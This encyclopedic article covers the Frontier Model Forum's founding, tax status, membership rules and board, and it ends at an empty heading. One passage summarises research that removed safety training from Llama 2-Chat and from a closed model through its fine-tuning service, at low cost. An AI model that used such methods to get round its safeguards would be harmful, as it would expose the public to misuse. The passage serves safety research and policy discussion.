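# The Frontier Model Forum: founding, membership and governance

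## What the Forum is and the terms needed to follow its history

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit trade association of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six firms were still its only members in October 2026. According to its website, executive director Chris Meserole leads it, an operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees it, and fees from those firms fund it. The Forum has no power to bind anyone, so members and outsiders can choose whether to adopt the practices it recommends. Its *Membership* page lists what a company must show to join but mentions no penalty for a member that later stops meeting those conditions.

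The Frontier Model Forum's public work consists mostly of publications. Its *Publications* list contains 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects such as how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and how to secure AI agents. Members also share information privately. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that member firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards) and improved safety protocols. This is the Forum's own account, and outsiders do not see the exchanges.

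### Frontier models, open weights and safety frameworks

"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model, able to write, code and reason across many tasks, that matches or exceeds the best models available at the time. The term is therefore relative, and the models it covers change quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in one week of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model performance.

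There is no agreed definition of a frontier model, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. The most common approach compares a model with its rivals. Governments and companies used it in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the Forum uses it too, with a looser version for deciding who may join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and extends the term to agents and robots built on such models. An older definition, published by Markus Anderljung and co-authors in July 2023, three weeks before the Forum's launch, is based on danger. It reserves the term for highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The two definitions overlap, but a model can lead the field on ordinary tasks without posing such a risk.

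Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model* that legislators have mostly preferred to count computation, which is easy to measure and hard to fake. The unit is the floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic that a computer performs during training. The European Union's AI Act avoids the word "frontier" but presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes current gains largely to further training on specific tasks after the main run, which a count can miss if it stops too early. California's law includes this later training in the total.

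Few companies develop frontier models, however one defines the term. In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. They came from 12 developers, twice the number of Forum members.

Cost explains much of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that a training programme for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections that this will reach one to three billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, which the paper treats as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, also requires three to five billion dollars of capital and roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. These figures are estimates, some of them from a consultancy, but even the low ends rule out most firms and universities. The paper adds that a determined state can always build a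 model equal to last year's, but the frontier will have advanced by the time it does.

Frontier developers differ over whether to release their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's own service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control.

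*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed models' built-in safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights are public, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service. Closing a model is therefore not a complete defence, but the attack costs far less when the weights are public, and nobody can then reverse it.

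The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet support restricting open weights, and advised the government to build up its capacity to monitor them. The industry is divided, including the Forum's own members. Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Meta, like the chipmaker Nvidia and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, favours open ones.

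A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The developer tests whether a model can give meaningful help with, for example, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyber attacks, and compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced ascending AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses five Critical Capability Levels.

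The developer writes the policy, chooses the thresholds and runs most of the tests. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Some companies outside the Forum also have such policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Cohere, xAI, Naver and G42.

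### A business league under US tax law

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the paragraph of the US tax code that exempts business leagues, chambers of commerce and some other groups from federal income tax. The US tax authority (IRS) defines a business league as an association of persons who share a business interest and whose purpose is to promote it. According to the IRS's *IRC 501(c)(6)*, "persons" includes corporations, so six companies can form a business league.

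The league may not carry on a kind of business ordinarily run for profit, even if that business only covers its costs. None of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual, though it may refund part of members' dues. Its activities must improve conditions in a whole line of business, which generally means an entire industry or all of that industry within one area. Services to particular firms do not qualify.

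The IRS enforces this last condition. In *Determination Letter 202052025* (2020), it revoked the exemption of an association of distributors who all had contracts with the same products company, because the group promoted two brands rather than a trade. *Determination Letter 1349019* (2013) is closer to the Forum's field. The applicant planned to develop a technical standard, and the IRS refused the exemption because the standard would benefit only a segment of the industries concerned, mainly the organisation's own members. The IRS also found that the plan could create a market for software from the founder's company.

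Neither letter concerns the Forum, but they show where an association of six firms could face questions. Under IRS audit guidance, examiners should check whether a league's actual membership covers only part of a line of business. The Forum's members make up a large part of frontier model development but a small part of AI as a whole, so the result depends on which of these counts as the line of business. The Forum publishes its papers for anyone to use, which supports its claim to serve more than its members. The six firms' exchange of information about vulnerabilities supports that claim less directly.

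The Forum is a business league, a type of non-profit that exists to benefit its industry. This makes it legally different from a charity. US charities come under section 501(c)(3), and the IRS requires them to operate exclusively for exempt purposes and forbids them to operate for the benefit of private interests. The Forum states that it provides public benefits related to AI safety and security, and its legal form allows this. The IRS's *Examples of common business interests* lists promoting higher business standards first, and safer models can serve both the public and the developers. Where those interests diverge, however, the tax rules for a business league do not require its board to put the public first.

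The forms also differ in which tax deductions contributors can take. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity but cannot deduct payments to a business league as charitable contributions. The IRS does let a company deduct those payments as a business expense if they are ordinary and necessary to its trade, so the difference may be slight for a corporation paying dues. It matters more to an individual who might want to support safety work, so the business-league form suits a body that expects its members to pay.

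Charities and business leagues must both show their three latest annual returns to anyone who asks. Business leagues, unlike charities, generally do not have to report their contributors' names to the IRS.

Charities and business leagues differ most in how far they may lobby. A charity risks its tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation become a substantial part of its activities. The IRS judges this on the overall facts, such as staff time and money spent, unless the charity chooses to be measured against a spending cap tied to its total budget. A charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, but a business league may engage in some political activity. A league may also lobby on anything relevant to its members' common interest, and the IRS (2006) even accepted lobbying as a league's sole activity. However, the league may have to either tell its members what share of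 their dues went to lobbying or pay a tax on that amount.

The Forum says that it does not lobby. This is its own choice, since its legal form allows lobbying, and it could change the policy without endangering its tax status. The IRS defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, meaning the acts, bills and resolutions of Congress, state legislatures, local councils and similar bodies. The Forum has sent comments to the US standards agency NIST and to the government's AI testing centre, and in March 2025 it answered a request for views on the federal AI Action Plan. Such advice to executive agencies falls outside the definition. Its testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 would count as lobbying only if it argued for or against some action by Congress. The Forum can therefore take a regular part in making policy without lobbying as the IRS defines it. Its statement does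 not cover what its six members do on their own behalf.

### What an industry body can do to a firm that breaks its rules

The Forum is a trade association, an organization that promotes the shared interests of its member firms. The most it can do to a member is withdraw the benefits of membership. Its published rules specify no penalty for a member that ignores a Forum brief on testing.

A standards body writes technical rules for others to adopt. The best-known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental organisation founded in 1947 whose members are national standards organisations. Wikipedia's *International Organization for Standardization* describes it as the largest developer of voluntary international standards, having developed more than twenty thousand. ISO does not inspect companies. According to its website, outside certification bodies issue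 the certificates, and complaints about false claims of certification should go to them. A firm that departs from an ISO standard may lose its certificate and the customers who require one, but ISO cannot fine it or stop it trading.

A self-regulatory organisation both sets rules for an industry and punishes firms that break them. The one for US brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is responsible under federal law for supervising its member firms, according to its *Key Statistics*. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* page records a $20 million fine on UBS Financial Services for anti-money-laundering violations and the expulsion of a smaller firm, Reid & Rudiger, whose cofounders FINRA also barred. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* cites a law firm's analysis showing that FINRA took 431 disciplinary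 actions in 2025 and imposed $154 million in sanctions. The number of actions had fallen by 22 per cent in a year, but the powers behind them rest on statute and do not depend on the goodwill of the firm under investigation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 three Forum members were planning a separate standards body modelled on FINRA.

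### Timeline

The dates up to June 2026 come from the Forum's list of publications. The September entry comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the December entry comes from *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware).

- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Forum.
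- 25 October 2023: The four founders announce its executive director.
- 1 April 2024: The AI Safety Fund, a research fund set up alongside the Forum, opens its first round of grants.
- 20 May 2024: Amazon and Meta join.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces an information-sharing agreement among its members.
- 22 April 2025: The Forum begins a series of technical reports on safety frameworks.
- 16 February 2026: The Forum reports that members have shared information under the agreement.
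- 4 June 2026: The Forum testifies at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- 21 December 2026: Comments close on the Forum's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

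## The launch in July 2023 and what the four founders promised

### The White House commitments of 21 July 2023

On 21 July 2023, five days before they announced the Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the US government that they would set up or join a body of this kind. President Biden had brought them to the White House with Amazon, Meta and the AI start-up Inflection to announce a set of voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the administration's fact sheet, lists the seven companies.

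The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-team their major new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's capabilities and limits, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI to help with large public problems. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks them. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*, observers pointed out that AI firms already followed many of these practices.

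The Forum corresponds to the second commitment, in which each company promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards on frontier AI safety. Companies could use the forum or mechanism to share information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up technical working groups. The wording is loose enough that a company could comply by joining an existing body, and a "mechanism" need not be an organisation.

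The founders did not mention the White House commitments when they announced the Forum. They credited the US government only in general terms, alongside the UK, the European Union and others. The evidence for a connection is therefore the timing and the shared language. The Forum's fourth objective lists climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, the same three examples, in the same order, as the eighth White House commitment. At the time, Zakrzewski and Tiku's Washington Post report, *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, described the Forum as building on the White House promises. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the Forum lent the commitments weight.

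### Three signatories that were not founders

Amazon, Meta and Inflection signed the commitments but did not help to found the Forum. None of the launch coverage cited here explains why. Ee and O'Brien noted their absence and wrote that it was unclear whether they would join later. OpenAI's spokeswoman Kayla Wood told the Washington Post that this was "an initial launch" and that more companies were welcome, which leaves open whether the founders had invited the other three.

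A disagreement over open weights may explain Meta's absence. Earlier that month, Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download. After noting that Meta was absent, Zakrzewski and Tiku cited recent podcast comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not object to Llama 2 itself but was "very concerned about where it's going". His remarks show that the companies disagreed, but not that the founders kept Meta out or that Meta refused to join. The published membership conditions do not mention open weights.

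A gap in technical ability does not explain well why Microsoft was a founder and Amazon was not. The White House text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models then on the market. It lists nothing under Microsoft's own name, although Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. These are only examples, so they don't show which company was ahead, but they give no reason to admit Microsoft and leave out Amazon.

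According to the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, Biden and Vice President Harris had already called in the chief executives of the four founders, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, in May 2023, describing them as the leaders of companies at the forefront of AI. The Forum may have grown out of that smaller group, but this is a guess based on the matching names, since the fact sheet mentions no plan for a joint body.

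The other three companies did not break their promise to the White House by staying out, because they could still choose another forum or mechanism. Ee and O'Brien suggested they might share information on a more limited or occasional basis. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum the following year, but Inflection was still not a member in October 2026.

### The four objectives

Anthropic (2023) published the joint announcement on 26 July 2023, and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* carries the same text. The four companies described the Forum as an industry body for the safe and responsible development of frontier models, and gave it four objectives:

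1. Advance safety research, so as to reduce risks and make possible "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety".
2. Identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand what the technology can do, where it fails and what effects it has.
3. Exchange what is known about trust and safety risks with governments, researchers, civil society and other companies.
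4. Support applications that address large social problems, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The founders chose three areas of work for the coming year. They would promote best practices across industry, government, civil society and academia, with an emphasis on safety standards. They would also coordinate research and set up secure ways for companies, governments and other interested parties to share information about risks, borrowing from the rules cybersecurity researchers follow when they disclose a flaw.

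The research programme was the most specific of the three. It included adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), mechanistic interpretability (working out which calculations inside a model produce its answers) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too large or difficult for people to check directly). The founders also listed research access for independent scientists, anomaly detection, and emergent behaviours (abilities or habits that a model's developers did not aim for). They planned to begin with a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models.

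Such a library would only partly enable the independent evaluations in the first objective. Anyone could read a published test, but an outsider would need enough access to a closed model to run it. The founders listed that access as a subject for research but did not promise to grant it.

The fourth objective did not match any of the three areas of work. The founders named no project, budget or partner for climate or cancer applications, so this objective was the least developed from the start. The Forum later dropped it.

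The announcement also covers fewer topics than the White House commitments the same four companies had made five days earlier. It does not mention bias, privacy or the labelling of AI-generated media. The companies remained individually committed to that work but did not assign it to the Forum.

### Three conditions for joining

The founders opened membership to organisations that met three conditions. An applicant had to develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defined them. It had to show a strong commitment to frontier model safety, "including through technical and institutional approaches", and be willing to take part in joint projects and support the Forum's development and operation.

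Only the first condition came with a definition. The founders did not explain what counts as a strong commitment, and they required no published safety framework, outside test or minimum spending on safety. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré called the required commitment "general and mostly unspecified". The third condition could include paying fees, but the founders named no amount. They also did not say who would judge applications or whether a member could lose its place. The Forum later published fuller entry criteria.

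### The first definition of a frontier model

The founders defined frontier models as large systems that can handle many different tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The requirement to handle many tasks excludes specialised systems, such as a model that only generates images. The requirement to exceed existing models becomes a problem once a company releases a model, because that model is then an existing one and cannot exceed itself.

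Suppose a company finishes a model stronger than any available. The day before release, the model exceeds the most advanced existing models, so it is a frontier model. Once released, it becomes the most advanced existing model and cannot exceed itself, so it no longer meets the definition, although the model has not changed.

The result is worse for membership, because an applicant had to deploy frontier models as well as develop them. A deployed model already exists, so it cannot exceed the most advanced existing model. Read literally, the first condition would have excluded every company, including the four founders.

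The definition works better if "existing models" means other companies' models, because a released model could then keep its status until a rival overtook it. But if capability means overall strength, only one company can lead at a time, so GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 could not all have qualified in July 2023. More companies could qualify if leading in a single skill were enough, but the founders named no skills or tests for deciding this.

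"Currently" might also refer to the date of the announcement. Any later model that beat the best models of July 2023 would then permanently count as a frontier model. On that reading, no company had deployed one by launch day, and the number of eligible companies would grow every year as the technology improved.

The founders most likely had their next models in mind. Journalists interpreted the condition in different ways. SiliconANGLE's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic join forces to promote safe AI development* (2023) described members as companies working on models that will exceed current ones. *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators* (2023), from the US business news programme Marketplace, reported that membership was open to any organisation that "has developed and deployed" a frontier model. SiliconANGLE's version can include all four founders, but it would also admit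 any company that credibly claimed to be building something better than GPT-4, so the founders would have had to decide which claims to believe.

The White House commitments have a similar scope. They applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which makes sense because their purpose was to make companies test and protect new models before releasing them. The founders used nearly the same idea to decide which companies could join, but they needed a description that a company's existing products could meet.

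Other definitions from 2023 avoid parts of the problem. That September, the White House issued a second version of the commitments, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one. A firm behind the leaders could therefore have a model within scope, which suits a pledge open to many firms but would not identify the leaders for a membership test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by the danger they pose, so a model's status does not change when it goes on sale. However, someone must judge that danger, which is harder than ranking models.

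The definition also affected which risks the Forum would address, because products already in use fall outside its main subject if frontier models are always the next ones. Zakrzewski and Tiku compared this focus with Sam Altman's statements on a world tour in May and June 2023. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told audiences that he was not asking governments to regulate current models and that regulation should wait for far more powerful ones. The Forum later changed its definition to one based on models widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Our mission* calls this version "intentionally more expansive" than one limited to the current state of the art.

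### The institutions the founders planned

The founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Its members would have a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The companies also promised to establish a charter, governance arrangements and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead this work.

Under this plan the advisory board could make recommendations, but the founders did not give it a vote, a budget or a right to publish its advice. They did not say who would choose its members, and they did not reserve any seats for outsiders on the executive board. The companies could therefore appoint a varied advisory board and still make every decision themselves. The Frontier Model Forum still described the advisory board in the future tense on a later version of its website.

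They also planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" about the Forum's design and ways to work together. Of the founders' promises, this one had the shortest deadline and possibly gave outsiders the best chance to influence the charter, provided the companies consulted them before settling its terms.

Finally, the founders offered to support government efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and to look for ways to work with two organisations, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. Google and Microsoft had helped to found the Partnership in 2016 as a non-profit for best practices in AI. In the announcement, the founders described both organisations as "multi-stakeholder efforts", a term that did not fit the Forum because its members would all be developers.

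### How people received the launch

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the Forum "a vital step to bring the tech sector together", and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wanted the developers of the most powerful models to agree on safety practices. Both spoke for founding companies, so their approval is weak evidence.

Some outsiders also welcomed it. In an online discussion of the announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), one contributor expected the main benefit to come from sharing new safety tests, because once several developers had shown that a test was workable, regulators could quickly make it compulsory for all of them. Another commenter, SammyDMartin, saw little in the plan that would speed up the development of more capable AI, and liked it more after noticing that Meta was not among the founders.

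Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a fellow at Harvard, told Marketplace that any attempt at a collaborative organisation was a step in the right direction, and that companies need a safe place to test systems and compare practices. But she objected to companies making the rules alone. She argued that asking the firms that build AI models to judge the models' harms was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change, because the companies have other incentives. She wanted governments, civil society and the businesses that use the models to be part of any such body.

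"We don't need yet another global advisory body," said Chowdhury, who offered Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing content, as a partial model. A trust pays the board's members, so Meta does not control the money. Members earn enough to treat the work as a job, and the board's decisions are enforceable. The Forum's founders had promised none of these things for their advisory board.

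Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, went further, telling the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people, PYMNTS reported. She also thought that fear of machines taking over drew attention away from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. The announcement did not mention privacy or bias, which gives her second complaint some support, although the founders' testing plans also covered more immediate dangers than a machine takeover.

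Distrust of the companies predated the Forum. At a Senate hearing the day before the launch, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already escaped oversight during the growth of social media. "We're talking about the same people," he said. Zakrzewski and Tiku also reported that consumer advocates had long criticized self-regulatory bodies for diverting policymakers from passing laws. Congress was still in the early stages of work on AI legislation, so in July 2023 nobody could show that the Forum had delayed a law. Harrison Dupré considered the Forum "mostly symbolic" without government power to enforce its rules, but accepted that it was a start.

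Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying, answered the worry about influence differently. He told Fortune that companies approach policymakers on behalf of their shareholders, not out of altruism (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). He still expected lawmakers to use the Forum, because its members know how they built their models and what data went into them. Legislators have the power to make the rules, and Fagan concluded that preventing undue influence "is the burden of the policymaker".

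Fagan is right that a trade association cannot pass a weak law. But he also told Fortune that regulators "will always be behind" the companies in knowledge, which makes it hard for lawmakers to avoid passing one. A legislator who depends on developers for information may not notice what they have left out. Independent tests like those in the Forum's first objective could narrow the knowledge gap if outsiders ran them and published the results. Chowdhury's proposal would address the problem earlier by including people with other interests in the body that produces the advice.

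### A checklist of the promises

Marketplace observed at the time that the Forum had no concrete targets for judging its success. The announcement does contain commitments that readers can check against later events, though few have a firm deadline. The table lists each commitment with the timing the founders gave and, in the last column, suggested evidence that would show whether it was met.

| What the founders promised | Timing | Evidence to look for |
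|---|---|---|
| Consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design | "In the coming weeks" | A record of whom they consulted and what changed |
| Establish an advisory board with diverse members | "Over the coming months" | Names of members and a description of their role |
| Adopt a charter and governance arrangements | No separate date | Published rules or official filings |
| Create an executive board and a working group | No separate date | Names of members and their powers |
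| Arrange funding | No separate date | Accounts that show who pays |
| Promote best practices and safety standards | Over the coming year | Publications, and signs that companies follow them |
| Identify open safety questions and coordinate research | Over the coming year | A research agenda and joint projects |
| Build a public library of evaluations and benchmarks | An initial focus of the first year | Tests that anyone can obtain |
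| Set up secure information-sharing among companies, governments and others | Over the coming year | An agreement, and reports of its use |
| Support applications for major social problems | No date | Projects or grants |
| Admit other organisations that meet the three conditions | No date | New members from outside the founding four |
| Support government initiatives and explore work with the Partnership on AI and MLCommons | No date | Submissions to governments and joint work |

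## Incorporation, the board, the director and the missing advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum, announced in July 2023, became a Delaware corporation named Frontier Model Forum, Inc. before the end of the year. The four founding companies chose its executive director in October, and each had a representative on its board. They also kept promising an advisory board of outsiders, but there is no sign that anyone ever served on it.

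### The corporation

Much of the public evidence about the Forum's legal structure comes from its first Form 990, the yearly return of a US tax-exempt organisation. The website Siviq republishes the Forum's answers. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024, and executive director Chris Meserole signed it on 13 February 2025. It lists the Forum's legal home as Delaware, its address as Palo Alto, California, and its employer identification number as 93-3755892.

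The form requires only the year of formation, 2023, so the exact date is uncertain. The Forum's first accounting year began on 1 July, but an accounting year can start before the organisation has done anything. At the launch on 26 July, the founders were still promising to establish a charter, which suggests that they incorporated the Forum later in the year. The certificate of incorporation in Delaware's records would show the date.

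Form 990 also has a space for explaining how the public can see an organisation's governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. The Forum wrote that it had spent its first year developing "these foundational governing documents and policies". It had recently added information about eligibility, governance and its mandate to its website, and it planned to do more the following year. A website summary is less useful than the bylaws, which would normally show how many votes a decision needs and how a member can leave or lose its seat. In September 2026, the governance text on the Forum's website was still two short paragraphs and a pointer to further reading.

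### Chris Meserole's appointment and role

The four founders announced Meserole as the Forum's first executive director on 25 October 2023, the date on OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and been a fellow in the foreign policy programme.

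Meserole's background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose reasoning people can follow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he had worked extensively on protecting large AI systems against accidents and misuse. He co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies also set up to deal with a shared risk. He had also organised unofficial talks between the United States and China on AI and national security, focusing on safety and testing.

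Meserole had also been an outside adviser, as a member of the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, an effort by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content from the internet. His biography mentions no job at an AI developer, which may have made him easier for four competitors to accept. It also meant that he would depend on the members' staff to learn how their models work.

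The founders made Chris Meserole responsible for "helping the Forum fulfill its mission". The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeats the four objectives from the launch, which range from safety research to socially useful applications. The announcement gives him no authority over the member firms, such as a right to inspect a model or demand a safety framework.

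Meserole was the Forum's only employee for about five months, until it hired a second in March 2024. Employees of the member companies had already begun the technical work. On the day he was appointed, the Forum published a working group's definition of red teaming, with case studies from the members.

Meserole has since become the Forum's public voice. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), delivered to a House subcommittee on 4 June, he said he had joined because the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about frontier AI. He said he would not advocate or lobby for specific policy measures, but he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control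 law. These recommendations are general, but they serve the Forum's interests as well as the public's.

He very probably still held the post in December 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) gives him the title in June, and the Forum's website still did on 9 September. Searches found no later announcement of his departure or a successor.

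### How the member firms control the board

The Forum has one class of voting members, and each voting member appoints one director. The return does not name the voting members, but the directors it lists match the four founding companies. Microsoft and Anthropic therefore have one seat each, although Microsoft is far larger.

The Forum also reported on its Form 990 that no board decisions needed the approval of members or anyone else outside the board. Its members therefore choose the directors, and the directors decide everything else, including the budget and the work programme. Delaware law may still give members a vote on a few fundamental matters, such as closing the organisation down. The lack of an approval requirement matters little in practice to member companies, which can instruct the employees they put on the board, but it matters more to outsiders, because no funder, regulator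 or panel of advisers had a right to block a decision.

The return lists five voting directors at the end of the first year and counts four as independent. Those four are not necessarily outsiders, because the form uses "independent" in a narrow sense. Broadly, a director is independent if the organisation does not employ them, does not pay them more than a small amount for other work, and has no significant business dealings with them or their family. A Google employee can therefore be an independent director of the Forum, even though Google pays fees to the Forum and is affected by its recommendations.

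Besides Meserole, the return lists Michael Sellitto, Anna Makanju, Natasha Crampton, Nicklas Lundblad and Jack Clark, who left the board in October 2023. Without Clark there are five directors. Meserole is the only one whom the Forum employed, so the four "independent" directors must be the companies' representatives. Since those four worked for member firms, the board had no independent director in the ordinary sense of the word.

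The appointment rule does not easily explain Meserole's place on this first board. Four companies with one appointment each produce four directors, but the return lists him as both a director and an officer, and the total of five voting directors is correct only if he had a vote. The bylaws may have given the executive director a seat automatically. If the board decided by simple majority, he could have broken a two-two tie among the companies' directors. He would also have been the only director who worked on the Forum full time, since the others averaged one hour a week.

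The Forum reported that it keeps minutes of its board meetings and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Each year, directors sign a statement that they have read the policy and agree to follow it, and some must also disclose financial interests and family ties. These rules can catch a director who steers a contract to a relative. They are less suited to the more obvious conflict on this board, where a director who was seated to represent an employer helps write guidance that could cost that employer money or delay its products.

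In its first year the Forum had no whistleblower policy and no policy on keeping and destroying documents. US tax law requires neither, and a new organisation with two employees may not have written them yet. A whistleblower policy would be useful in a body that handles confidential reports about dangerous capabilities, because a worried employee would otherwise have to complain to a director who works for one of the companies concerned.

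The board also has power over Meserole's position. According to the return, "independent persons" decided his salary, supported by comparisons with similar jobs, and the board documented the process. If "independent" means the same there as in the count of directors, these people could all have been employees of member firms. This is normal in a trade association, where the director works for the members, but it limits how far Meserole could criticise a member in public.

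### The six representatives

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six people as "Board members", one from each company. The updates page on the Forum's website dates the executive director's accompanying letter to 22 December 2025. Having one representative per company fits the appointment rule in the tax return and the website's description of an operating board of members' representatives, so these six were almost certainly the whole operating board at that date. The table compares them with the directors in the earlier return. That return does not name employers, so the table matches people to companies from their known posts and, for Lundblad, by elimination.

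| Company | Director, July 2023 to June 2024 | Director, December 2025 | Job title in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None listed | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark (to October 2023), Michael Sellitto | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Nicklas Lundblad | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
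| Meta | None listed | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, six weeks before the first accounting year ended, but the return lists no director from either company. They may not have chosen anyone by then. By December 2025 they had the same representation as the founders.

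Meserole is missing from the December 2025 list. He may have left the board, or the Forum may have listed only the companies' appointees. If he no longer votes, the board could split three against three. The Forum's website does not explain what would happen in a tie.

Four of the six directors work in policy or government relations. Sellitto heads global affairs at Anthropic, Larter leads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, Zvyagina directs AI policy and governance at Meta, and Baker leads national security policy at OpenAI. Crampton is responsible for how Microsoft itself develops and uses AI, which is closer to internal oversight. Foster's title names a part of Amazon's cloud business but not her role in it. None of the six has a title in safety research or security engineering.

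Policy staff suit some of the board's work because they know which rules governments are considering and are used to negotiating for their companies. But the Forum's recommendations mostly concern how to test models, protect weights and limit dangerous capabilities, and a head of policy usually cannot order a research team to change its tests. A director who agrees to a practice at the Forum may still have to persuade colleagues to adopt it.

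Technical specialists take part at a lower level. The Forum's biology programme, for example, holds a working group every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms. According to the annual report, these meetings informed three of the Forum's issue briefs, including one on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Outsiders therefore have some influence on what the Forum publishes, but representatives of the six companies oversee its work.

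### What happened to the advisory board

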